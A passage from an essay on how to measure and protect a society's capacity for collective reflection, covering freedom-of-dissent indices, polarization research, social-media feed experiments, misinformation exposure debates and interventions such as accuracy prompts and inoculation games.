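Other measures concern the conditions in which people reflect. Freedom to dissent is the best documented of these. V-Dem's experts also rate it, as part of a dataset of over 32 million entries from more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts (V-Dem Institute, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). Citing V-Dem's findings, WEXFO (2026), a Norwegian forum on free expression, reports that freedom of expression declined in 44 countries in 2025 and that no other democratic right is deteriorating as much. If Mill is right about how people correct their mistakes, this decline is probably the clearest current warning about whole countries' capacity for reflection.

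The legal freedom to dissent doesn't ensure that anyone uses it or that anyone listens. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people in different countries judged true and false statements for and against Russia. In countries with a freer press, people were better at telling true pro-Russian claims from false ones. But their response bias, the tendency to judge claims true or false regardless of accuracy, also differed more between pro- and anti-Russian claims, in line with the dominant story in their media. A free press may therefore improve people's judgment and still leave them readier to accept one side's claims.

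Researchers can also look for distrust in what people write. *Measuring Epistemic Trust* (2024) describes software that detects when people reject what someone says because they doubt that person's competence or sincerity. Such comments were fairly rare across 954 political communities on Reddit. They were more common in communities devoted to conspiracy theories and less common where moderators enforced strong norms about evidence. A low level of expressed distrust could mean that people have good reason to trust each other, or that moderators remove anyone who complains, so researchers also need to measure dissent. Hostility between political camps, another popular indicator, is similarly hard to interpret.

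One could instead measure how quickly a society corrects errors once there is good evidence against them. In 1998 *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and did not fully retract it until 2010. An average of many such delays would bear directly on a society's capacity for reflection, but researchers can only count errors that people eventually recognised. A society that never admits a mistake would therefore have no delays to count. One that gives in quickly to every campaign would have short delays, but it would also retract some true claims. For moral errors, people may not even agree that an error occurred.

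Variety of sources is easier to measure, although the number of outlets is a poor measure if most people use the same one. To deal with a similar problem when measuring competition in a market, economists square each firm's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. Suppose the town gets 70 percent of its news from the feed and 10 percent from each of three newspapers. The sum is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and 1/0.52 is about 1.9, so the town has the equivalent of fewer than two equally popular sources. Even this figure may be too high, because all three newspapers might reprint the same agency's reports.

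What matters in that case is whether people's judgments are independent. Suppose a thousand people at the town's fair guess the weight of a bull, and a typical guess is off by 100 kilograms. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average guess will typically be off by about 3 kilograms. If everyone has read the same misleading poster, their errors will lean the same way, and the average will keep the part they share. Statisticians describe this with *r*, the correlation between any two people's errors. A crowd of *n* people averages out error only as well as

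*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people would. With a correlation of just 0.05, the thousand people are worth 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) = 1,000/50.95, or about 20. Their average will typically be off by about 23 kilograms. Inviting more people hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 20 here, even for a crowd of a million. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would make the thousand people worth about 91. A town that wants better collective judgment may therefore gain more from a second independent newspaper than from doubling the turnout at its meetings.

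The calculation needs a correct answer to measure errors against. On moral questions, researchers can see only that people agree, and people may agree because they copied each other or because they all noticed the same good reason. Complete independence would also be a strange goal, because residents could achieve it by never speaking to one another, and then nobody would hear an argument she hadn't thought of herself. A town needs people who form a view before they hear the crowd's and then listen to each other's reasons, so a high independence score is a good sign only if the discussion is good as well.

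### How would anyone know that the measures work?

Before we can trust a thermometer, we have to check that it gives the right temperature, but to do that we seem to need the right temperature already. In *Does this democracy work?* (2025), the philosopher Richard Williams (not the Williams of the argument about moral catastrophes) thinks that anyone assessing a democracy's reliability faces the same circle. We need to know whether an election was reliable to know whether it led to the right decision, but to know whether it was reliable, we need to know whether it leads to right decisions.

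One possible solution is to judge the process by its inputs, such as how well informed, sincere and independent the voters are. A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet seems to support this approach. If voters choose independently between two options and each voter is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. Richard Williams points out that the margin for error is small. If 1,001 voters are each right 52 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time, but if a few clever lies reduce that 52 to 48, the majority will be right only about 10 percent of the time. Without already knowing the right answers, no survey could show whether voters were right more or less than half the time.

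Researchers have looked for a substitute standard for judging voters' choices. William Berger and Adam Sales examined American presidential elections since 1980 and concluded that voters usually picked the candidate who would be better for economic growth. Richard Williams doesn't dispute that, but he denies that it shows political competence in general, because the candidate who is better for growth may be worse for justice. He also argues that if many voters believed the lies told during Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, that is some reason to doubt the result. But he adds that the lies may not have changed the result, and might even have pushed mistaken voters towards the right answer.

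The other approach is to judge the process by its results. The political philosopher David Estlund suggests looking at whether a system avoids disasters that everyone wants to avoid, such as famine and genocide. This test doesn't depend on a contested view of justice. It has appeal for reflection too, since a society that commits a massacre has surely failed in some way. But people disagree about which wars and epidemics belong on the list. A system that avoids catastrophes may also do badly on everything else, because people are more attentive when they have a lot to lose.

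Richard Williams prefers the approach taken by the makers of thermometers. They began with bodily sensations of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly agreed with those sensations, and then used the instruments to correct them. They set their scales by the boiling point of water, then switched to the temperature of steam when they found that the boiling point varied. Nobody had independent access to the true temperature, but the instruments and the judgments improved together. Researchers could treat democracy similarly, revising their view of an election as they learn more about the war it led to, and their view of the war as they learn more about the election. This is again the method of reflective equilibrium, with measurements among the things they adjust.

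As he acknowledges, measuring a society differs from taking a temperature in one respect, because publishing the result can change what was measured. If experts announce that a country's voters are incompetent, conscientious people may decide that voting carefully is pointless, which helps make the announcement true. Citizens may also suspect the experts of bias, sometimes rightly.

Someone who wants to protect reflection and leaves the resulting values open escapes part of this problem, because she doesn't claim that the process finds the truth about justice. She still has to show that her chosen inputs matter, and she can't do so by pointing out that people who score well come to share her opinions. She can test the inputs on factual questions, which have checkable answers. Such evidence supports sharing information and keeping judgments independent. Applying it to values takes an extra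 step, which Richard Williams resists because people who get every fact right can still have bad values.

Researchers are in a stronger position when they look for damage to a society's capacity for reflection. Faked photographs and the jailing of critics make it harder for people to find their mistakes, whatever those mistakes are, and researchers can document both without settling any moral question. This evidence doesn't show that a society reflects well, but it can justify a claim that its reflection has become worse in a particular way.

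### Measures as targets

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. A measure of reflection would be vulnerable to this as soon as money or reputation depended on it. Schools that had to raise scores on the cognitive reflection test could drill pupils on its bat-and-ball problem. A social media company that promised to reduce belief in false headlines could do so most easily by teaching its users to distrust everything, as the town's course did. Politicians could learn to mention the common good in every speech. Richard Williams calls the results "Trojan horses", meaning self-interested proposals in public-spirited language, and these could easily score well on the Discourse Quality Index and with V-Dem's experts.

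Some measures are easier to abuse than others. A pupil who has practised the puzzles gets a higher score without learning to check her first thoughts about anything else. If she practises on a constantly changing stock of true and false claims, the easiest way to score well may be to learn how to check claims. Researchers can also keep some questions secret and have people with no stake in the result run the tests. It is safer to use a measure to find problems than to decide who gets funding. Even then, a government may be tempted to silence the people who make the score look bad, and for some measures, such as the amount of distrust in online comments, silencing them would improve the score.

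### One index or several?

A single index has some advantages. Journalists can report it, and a government can't easily explain away a fall. With many indicators, people can often find one that supports their story. Suppose researchers track twenty unrelated indicators, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of showing an alarming change by luck alone. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Combining several ratings of the same thing also reduces random error, which is a good reason for V-Dem to use many experts.

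Combining ratings of different things is less reasonable. A country that scores 90 out of 100 for discernment, 90 for civil discussion and 10 for freedom to dissent has the same average, 63, as a country that scores 63 on all three. But the first country's polite, well-informed citizens may be unable to raise the question that matters most. No amount of discernment makes up for that, so the average hides what people most need to know. Anyone who uses a weighted average instead has to decide how much freedom is worth how much civility, and people with different values will choose different weights.

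Flechtner treats discussion quality, gains in consistency and variety of views as separate requirements, and a group that fails any of them doesn't count as deliberating. That seems a better model for a society than an average. It would work best if researchers chose a short list of indicators from all three levels and published it before seeing the results, so that nobody could pick the convenient ones afterwards. The list would still reflect a judgment about what matters, but critics could see that judgment and dispute it.

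Most of the measures would have missed the change to the bullring town's news feed. Tests of literacy and reasoning would have shown no change. A test of whether residents could tell true headlines from false ones would also have shown none, because the footage was genuine. The residents' DRI might even have gone up, if the videos gave everybody the same reasons and led them to the same conclusion. V-Dem's experts rate whole countries and would hardly have noticed a change in one town. To catch the company, someone would have had to compare what the residents posted with what the feed showed them, and only the company had the records.

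## Do polarization and misinformation show that reflection is failing?

People who worry that their society has stopped reasoning well usually point to political hostility between neighbours and false stories that spread online. Neither sign is reliable enough for people to identify damaged reflection without a company's records. People can polarize for good reasons as well as bad ones, and researchers disagree about how much false material people see and how it affects them.

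### Issues, feelings and facts

A year after the town's vote on bullfighting, residents might disagree about whether the ring should be open. They might also dislike and distrust people on the other side, which political scientists call *affective polarization*. Or they might disagree about facts, such as whether the ring makes or loses money. Each kind of division can exist without the others. Two friends can vote on opposite sides and agree about the ring's finances, and groups that want nearly the same policy can dislike and distrust each other.

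Disagreement on an issue is the weakest evidence about anyone's reasoning. Good discussion can increase disagreement, as it did between Ana and Carla when they ranked policies for the bullring. An increase in open disagreement may even be an improvement if residents had previously kept their doubts to themselves.

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their own party and the other one from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is the gap between the two ratings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American gap has grown by an average of about 0.6 points a year over four decades. A wide gap doesn't prove that anyone is reasoning badly, since a family whose neighbours voted to expel it has good reason to feel cold towards them. The danger is that people who think their opponents are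 malicious have little reason to listen to them. Political scientists disagree about whether such hostility weakens support for democratic rules.

Disagreement about facts seems a better symptom, because when two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but surveys can exaggerate it. John Bullock and colleagues reported in 2015 that Democrats and Republicans gave much more similar answers to factual questions about politics when they were paid for correct ones, so some of the original gap apparently reflected party loyalty rather than belief. And a person who sincerely believes something false may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the evidence that reached her.

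### How sound reasoners can drift apart

Suppose two residents are each 50 percent sure that the bullring loses money. The mayor, who wants it closed, publishes a report saying that it does. The first resident thinks the chance of such a report is 0.8 if the ring really loses money and 0.2 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's confidence in response to evidence, gives

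(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

so she moves to 80 percent. The second resident thinks the mayor would let a failing ring close by itself, and attacks it mainly when it is doing well. She puts the two chances at 0.3 and 0.7, and the same formula takes her down to 30 percent. If they treat a second report in the same way, as fresh evidence, they will end up at about 94 and 16 percent.

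Both residents reasoned correctly from what they assumed about the mayor. They could test those assumptions by comparing his past reports with audited accounts, and if he had usually been right, the second resident should trust him more. Her reflection would be failing if she refused to look, and the town's would be failing if nobody could get the accounts.

People also have limited memories. *Rational Social and Political Polarization* (Singer et al., 2019) simulates groups whose members exchange reasons for and against a view. Each member takes the side whose remembered reasons have the greater total strength, and has to forget a reason when her memory is full. Groups tend to reach agreement when members forget their weakest reason, but tend to split into opposing camps when members forget the weakest reason *against their current view*.

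For example, suppose a resident can remember only three reasons. She remembers two reasons for a ban, with strengths of 5 and 3, and one against it, with a strength of 2. She then hears another reason against it, with a strength of 4. The reasons for a ban still outweigh those against it, 8 to 6, so she forgets the opposing reason of strength 2. Next she hears a weak reason for a ban, with a strength of 1, and forgets the opposing reason of strength 4. She now remembers only reasons for a ban. If she had forgotten the weakest reason each time, she would have kept the strong objection.

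Singer and colleagues argue that this way of forgetting is rational for people who can't remember everything, because it keeps their opinions coherent. But the resident now reasons as if nobody had ever given her the strong objection. She could have remembered the running score of 8 to 6 even after she forgot the details, and if she knows that she tends to remember reasons for her own side, she should be less confident than those reasons alone would justify. The simulation shows that a group can split even though its members listen to every reason they hear, but it is less convincing as a defence of the confidence they end up with.

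The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks the usual mathematical explanations leave out the fact that people can often predict which way their opinions will move, as when a student leaves for a college where almost everyone is on the left. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he points out that standard Bayesian reasoners can't do this. Their confidence today must equal the average of the levels it might reach tomorrow, weighted by how likely each level is, which is called the martingale property. The first resident has this property. Before the mayor acts, she expects to end up at 80 percent if he publishes the report and at 20 percent if he doesn't, with an even chance of each. The average is 50 percent, which is her confidence now, so she can't predict which way it will move.

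Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) argues that predictable shifts can be rational when evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. Word puzzles provide a simple case. Someone tosses a coin and shows a player a string of letters and gaps. If the coin lands heads, a word fits the string, and if it lands tails, no word does. Suppose the player finds the word half the time when there is one. Finding it makes her certain of heads. If she finds nothing, she can't tell how suspicious to be, but a string that hides a word may look more promising than one that doesn't. Her confidence might then turn out like this:

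| What happens | Chance | Her confidence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she finds the word | 1/4 | 1 |
| Heads, but she misses the word | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Tails, so there is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 |

She began at 1/2, so she has moved towards the truth in every row. Yet her average confidence in heads is 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 7/12, or about 58 percent. A second player, whose string hides a word only if the coin lands tails, would average about 42 percent. Anyone could predict before the toss that the two players' opinions will tend to diverge, although each player can expect to become more accurate by looking.

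This works only if the player is unsure how she ought to respond. If she could tell that 2/3 was the right level of confidence, she could work out that the coin had landed heads. Dorst proves that this kind of ambiguity is necessary and sufficient for predictable polarization to be rational. Polarization is rational in his sense, roughly, if a person can expect to decide at least as well by using the evidence as by ignoring it.

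MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree?* reports that Dorst sees the same process in politics. A bullring supporter who examines a critical study and finds a flaw has a clear reason to dismiss it. If she finds no flaw, she may just be unsure what to make of the study. If she keeps examining critical studies, her support for the bullring will gradually grow.

One objection is that she chose which studies to examine. Once she knows about this drift, she could search the studies that support her view for flaws just as hard, and not doing so looks like a failure of reflection even if each search was sensible. Another objection is that Dorst's proof covers only what could happen to rational people, and it takes experiments to find out whether actual partisans are like them.

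### Do better reasoners bend the evidence more?

The rival explanation is *motivated reasoning*, in which people assess evidence in a way that serves some goal other than finding the truth, such as staying on good terms with their own group. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a disturbing version of it in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). They gave some of their American participants figures from an imaginary test of a skin cream. In one version, 223 of the patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84 percent of non-users got better, compared with 75 percent of users. But at first glance the cream seems to work, because so many of its users recovered.

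As the researchers expected, people who were good with numbers were much more likely to get this right. Other participants saw the same figures presented as crime rates in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Their answers depended partly on their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Skilled people seemed to use their skill mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome. If so, teaching a town's residents statistics might make them argue more bitterly about the bullring's accounts.

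Later studies have weakened this conclusion. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether one early failure to replicate the result was a convincing repeat of the original. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans with figures about immigration. People made less use of their numerical ability when the correct answer went against their outlook, but the researchers found no evidence that more numerate people were more polarized. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), with its analysis fixed in advance, did not find good evidence for Kahan's theory. People still favoured answers that suited their ideology, but this bias didn't increase with numeracy in the way the theory predicts. Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) tried to address criticisms of the earlier replications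 and also found no effect.

Even where the pattern appears, it may not come from a wish to protect one's group. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) questions how much the experiments reveal about people's motives. Someone who has read for years that handgun bans reduce crime has a reason to double-check a table that seems to contradict this, and numerate people would be better at finding any mistake when they check. She would scrutinize the two sides unequally, as Dorst's selective readers do, but because of where she honestly expects to find mistakes.

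Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) supports a more hopeful view. In a large set of survey experiments, he gave people arguments and information about contested policies. Those who agreed and those who disagreed generally moved in the same direction, by similar small amounts. If an article raises support for a ban from 80 to 83 on a 100-point scale among its supporters and from 30 to 33 among its opponents, the gap stays at 50 points even though both groups responded to the article. A lasting gap is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped responding to arguments.

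Coppock's results mostly come from people reading short messages in surveys, away from friends who might mock them for changing their minds. Parallel shifts in opinion count against the idea that contrary evidence only hardens partisans' views, but they don't prove that people reason well, because a misleading article could also shift everyone by three points. People probably do judge claims that fit their views more leniently, but the idea that intelligence makes this worse is much less certain than it seemed in 2017.

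### What happens when researchers change the feed?

Many people blame social media for the hostility. Platforms rank posts largely by how likely users are to click, reply or keep watching, and critics fear this favours posts that flatter one side or insult the other. During the 2020 American election, outside academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test the effects on users who agreed to take part.

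*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises an experiment that replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw almost half as much uncivil material, but they also saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months they were no less polarized and knew no more about the news. A second team hid reshared posts and also found no change in polarization. Paying people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election had close to zero effect on polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization or political knowledge.

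*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory of the echo chamber, in which people hear only their own opinions repeated. Half of what a typical American user saw came from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning, and about 15 percent came from the other side. Cutting the like-minded share from 54 to 36 percent for one group changed none of the eight measures of attitudes, including hostility, extremity and belief in false claims, and the results ruled out all but small effects. This may be partly because politics made up only about 7 percent of what the typical user saw, and because most of the replacement posts came from neutral sources rather than opponents.

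Critics have questioned the conditions of the project. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experimenters therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the normal one. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during this period. Their criticism bears mainly on the finding that the algorithm reduced exposure to untrustworthy content. But if Facebook's ordinary feed shows more of that content than the feed in the study did, its effects on attitudes could be larger too. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected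 their independence.

A later experiment suggests another reason for the lack of effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment they ran without the platform's help. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. People who switched the algorithm off didn't become less conservative. It had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. So an experiment that only turns an algorithm off may find no effect even if the algorithm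 has already changed people. Hostility between the parties didn't change in either direction, which is another reason to treat opinions and feelings separately.

Changing how many hostile posts people see does affect their hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. A language model identified posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. Moving these posts down made people about two degrees warmer towards the other party after a week, and adding more of them made people about two and a half degrees colder. Seeing them also briefly made people angrier and sadder.

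Stray and colleagues then tried five alternative rankings on three platforms for six months around the 2024 election. Some moved constructive posts up, and one added news from trustworthy outlets with varied politics. On average, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, as participants felt warmer towards their opponents and cooler towards their own side. The researchers found no effect on empathy with opponents or support for partisan violence. Adding news reduced hostility, but people who saw it scored no better on a test of news knowledge. A platform could therefore reduce its users' hostility without making them better informed about the issues they argue over.

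| Experiment | Participants | Change | Length | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, 2020 | 23,391 on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram | Newest posts first | Three months | No detectable effect |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | A third less like-minded content | Three months | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | Algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | No detectable effect |
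| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | Hostile posts moved down or added | One week | About 2 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit | Five alternative rankings | Six months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

These experiments change what a few thousand people see while everyone else posts as usual. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that the experiments therefore miss a second effect. People who post learn which messages spread, and over time they write more like them. If insults to bullfighters reach ten times as many readers as a careful letter about the ring's accounts, campaigners will write insults, and even a resident with a chronological feed will read them. If so, small effects on individuals could coexist with serious damage to a whole town's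 discussions, but measuring that damage would require changing the ranking for entire communities.

Recent audits also complicate the echo chamber theory. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports research that suggests X's algorithm learns from people's angry replies and shows them more of what they dislike. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that left-leaning users got 80 percent more toxic posts from the algorithmic feed than from the accounts they followed, while right-leaning users saw no significant increase. Mill wanted people to hear opponents who make the best case for their view. A resident who sees only the rudest defenders of the ring may learn less about the other side than if she had seen none.

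*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites another audit, by Milli and colleagues, which found that X amplifies divisive content that users say they don't want. Such users resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The algorithm responds to a user's impulse to answer an insult, but it has no record that the user would rather be someone who doesn't answer.

### How much misinformation do people see?

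*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the public is far more alarmed about misinformation than the evidence warrants. Americans estimate that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation. But in one study of the period around the 2016 election, untrustworthy sites received only 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites. In another, which included television, fake news sites made up 0.1 percent of people's media diet. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls might have reached 126 million Americans before that election, but those posts made up only 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

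Exposure is also very uneven. One percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of the exposures to links from dubious sites around the 2016 election. If a thousand users had a thousand such exposures between them, ten people would average 80 each, and the other 990 would average about one for every five people. Budak and colleagues conclude that false and extreme material mostly reaches people who already want it, and that algorithms push the average user towards more moderate content. David Rothschild, one of Budak's co-authors, told Undark for *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

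Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi had made a similar case in 2023, warning that likes and shares are a poor guide to belief because people sometimes share a false story to mock it. Surveys can also mislead, since someone who has never heard of a conspiracy theory may tick "probably true" as a guess. Altay and Pfänder later found that people err more by doubting true news than by believing false news, which fits this view.

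A group led by the psychologist Ullrich Ecker replied in *Nature* in 2024 that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than these researchers suppose. Scientific American described the dispute that year as a vigorous debate about the extent of the problem. One reason for concern is that a minority can do a lot of harm. The small share of Americans who attacked the Capitol in January 2021 had heard for weeks that the election was stolen. The president and television also spread that claim, so a measure based on a list of untrustworthy websites would have missed much of its audience. And researchers can't ethically expose a random half of the country to misinformation for ten years, so limited experimental evidence of harm is only weak evidence that long exposure is harmless.

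Budak and colleagues accept some of this. They ask platforms to concentrate on the heaviest consumers, where they think the risk of harm is greatest, and they warn that the problem may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is less research. They also acknowledge that most studies rate whole websites. This can overcount misinformation, because untrustworthy sites also publish many true stories, and undercount it, because fact-checkers don't know every site. The two sides disagree most about what to count and who has the burden of proof.

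Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand showed in *Science* in 2024 that estimates of the harm from misinformation depend heavily on whether researchers count only stories that fact-checkers have flagged as false. They studied 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that circulated on Facebook in early 2021. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how reading such stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated, and they multiplied each story's estimated effect by the number of people who saw it. Flagged stories lowered intentions more per view, but few people saw them, so their estimated overall effect was a drop of only 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

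The most widely seen story was a *Chicago Tribune* report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that officials were investigating. Nearly 55 million people saw it on Facebook. The facts were accurate, but readers also needed to know how many people die in any two weeks without a vaccine, and the headline didn't include that. The estimate assumes that stories affect people on Facebook as they do in an experiment, and it measures intentions rather than actual vaccinations. Even if it is several times too high, the accurate stories would still have done more than the false ones to put people off vaccination.

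This finding partly supports both sides. Flagged falsehoods had little effect, as Budak and colleagues would expect, but misleading information had a large one, as Ecker's group would expect. The finding also matters for reflection, because a reader who grew cautious after reading about the doctor's death was responding fairly sensibly to a true report. Like the residents who saw only genuine footage of wounded bulls, she had been given an unrepresentative selection of facts.

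Alarm about misinformation can also do damage. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024), a commentary on the split among researchers, notes that some governments have passed misinformation laws to stop journalists from challenging misinformation. Since 2016, governments have arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists under such laws. Mill would have recognised this pattern, in which an authority declares a claim false and then punishes the people who might have shown it to be true.

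### When is division a symptom?

The same divide can have different causes. Boston Review's *Polarization or Propaganda?* compares two of them through recent books. Robert Talisse argues that people who spend time mostly with their own side grow more extreme. Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts instead blame media networks that spread propaganda. If a survey found the town split over the ring's accounts, we couldn't tell from it whether either explanation was right or whether the split was like the case of the two honest residents who trust the mayor differently. To find out, we would have to see how the residents respond when they can all check the same evidence.

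Suppose the council publishes ten years of audited accounts. If both camps adjust their estimates, even slightly, their capacity to learn is intact, and their remaining disagreement may come from what else they know. If one camp rejects the audit, the next question is whether it has grounds, such as the auditor being the mayor's cousin. A camp that would reject any auditor, whatever his record, has lost a way of finding out that it is wrong. Of the three kinds of division, disagreement about facts that survives this kind of test is the most informative about whether reflection is failing. Hostility matters mainly when it stops people from hearing each other, and disagreement over the issue itself is almost no evidence either way.

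A fall in polarization can also be misleading, because people can disagree less without reflecting more. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that civility between America's parties after the 1870s rested partly on an agreement to leave Black Southerners without the vote. Politicians got on better partly because they had stopped contesting a major moral question. A town could also become calmer because its news feed hid one side's views. Dictatorships often look united because few people there will tell a pollster that they disagree.

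The average level of misinformation is a poor guide to its effect on the people it affects most. The ten heavy consumers in the imaginary town may live among friends who repeat the same stories and mock every correction, while the other 990 hardly notice. Wei Dai's acquaintances, who couldn't be argued out of believing that an election had been stolen, may be in that position. Their ability to revise their beliefs could be badly damaged even if the national figures look fine. By contrast, the doctor's story reached more than a fifth of Facebook's American users but left them as able as before to change their minds once someone supplied the missing numbers.

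## Which interventions improve reasoning, and which only shift beliefs?

Readers who grew cautious after the story about the doctor's death needed one missing number, but the heaviest consumers of false stories may need much more. Researchers have tried many remedies, from one-line reminders to whole weekends of discussion. They often judge a remedy by whether people end up believing fewer falsehoods, but that doesn't show that anyone reasons better. If the bullring town's council gave every resident a list of a hundred false stories, the residents could reject all hundred and be no better at judging the next one.

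An intervention protects reflection if it makes people better at judging new cases, whichever side those cases favour, and the improvement lasts. A course that taught people to find holes only in one side's arguments would not meet this standard, however skilful they became. An intervention that only moves people towards an approved answer can still do good, since a true belief about a vaccine may save a life. But someone could often use the same method to promote a false answer.

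### Reminders and labels

*Empowering Individuals*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a toolbox by Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues (2024) that draws on 81 papers and sorts remedies for misinformation into nine types. The toolbox covers what individuals can do and leaves out changes to algorithms and to the profits from sensational content.

One of the simplest tools is the *accuracy prompt*, which asks people to consider whether something is true. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues argued in 2021 that people often share false headlines because they are thinking about other things, such as how friends will react, not because they don't care about truth. The researchers messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links from untrustworthy sites and asked them to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. Over the next day, these users shared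 links from somewhat better sources. Pennycook and David Rand later pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 participants and found that prompts cut people's intention to share false headlines by about 10 percent, for example from 30 people in a hundred to 27.

A prompt can help with new headlines from either side because it only directs attention. But it teaches nothing, so someone who can't tell a good source from a bad one gains little from a reminder to try, and a platform would have to keep reminding everyone else.

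Warning labels have larger effects. Martel and Rand reported in 2024 that fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent across 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Even people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers believed labelled headlines 12.9 percent less. But a label gives readers a verdict on only one story and can mislead them about others. In experiments that Pennycook and colleagues published in 2020, people who saw warnings on some false headlines became more likely to believe false headlines without warnings, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them.

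Labels could protect a town's capacity for reflection without improving anyone's reasoning, because that capacity depends partly on the information that reaches people. A label that links to the evidence lets readers check the verdict. The protection lasts only as long as the labellers are honest and people can challenge them.

### Does inoculation teach discernment?

*Inoculation*, named by analogy with vaccines, means showing people a weakened example of a misleading technique and explaining how it works, so that they will recognise it later. In the online game Bad News, which Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden helped to develop, the player runs a fake news operation and wins followers by stirring up fear and impersonating experts. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues also made short videos about techniques such as false dilemmas. They tested the videos in 2022 on 6,464 people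 in controlled experiments, then ran two as YouTube advertisements in a trial with 22,632 users. Within about a day, people who had seen an advertisement were roughly five percentage points better at identifying the technique in a sample post.

Both sides in most disputes use false dilemmas, so in principle a lesson in spotting them should apply to new cases on any side. This kind of teaching also seems to help people with the claims they are least inclined to question. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, found that a game helped people resist misinformation from publishers on their own political side.

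The main criticism is that players may become more suspicious of everything, as did the residents who took the town's course on fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination*, tested this by reanalysing five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. They used receiver operating characteristic analysis, which measures how often a participant rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives a score of 50%, and perfect judgement gives 100%. Lowering all of a participant's ratings by the same amount doesn't change the score, so it separates discernment from general suspicion. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games didn't raise this score, and players had mostly become readier to call any headline fake.

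Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the critics thought earlier studies had made the same mistake as the course's organisers by counting only the false headlines. Four teams later repeated an early experiment on the Bad News game with more true posts than the original. All four found that the game reduced belief in false posts, and reduced belief in true posts by the same or nearly the same amount.

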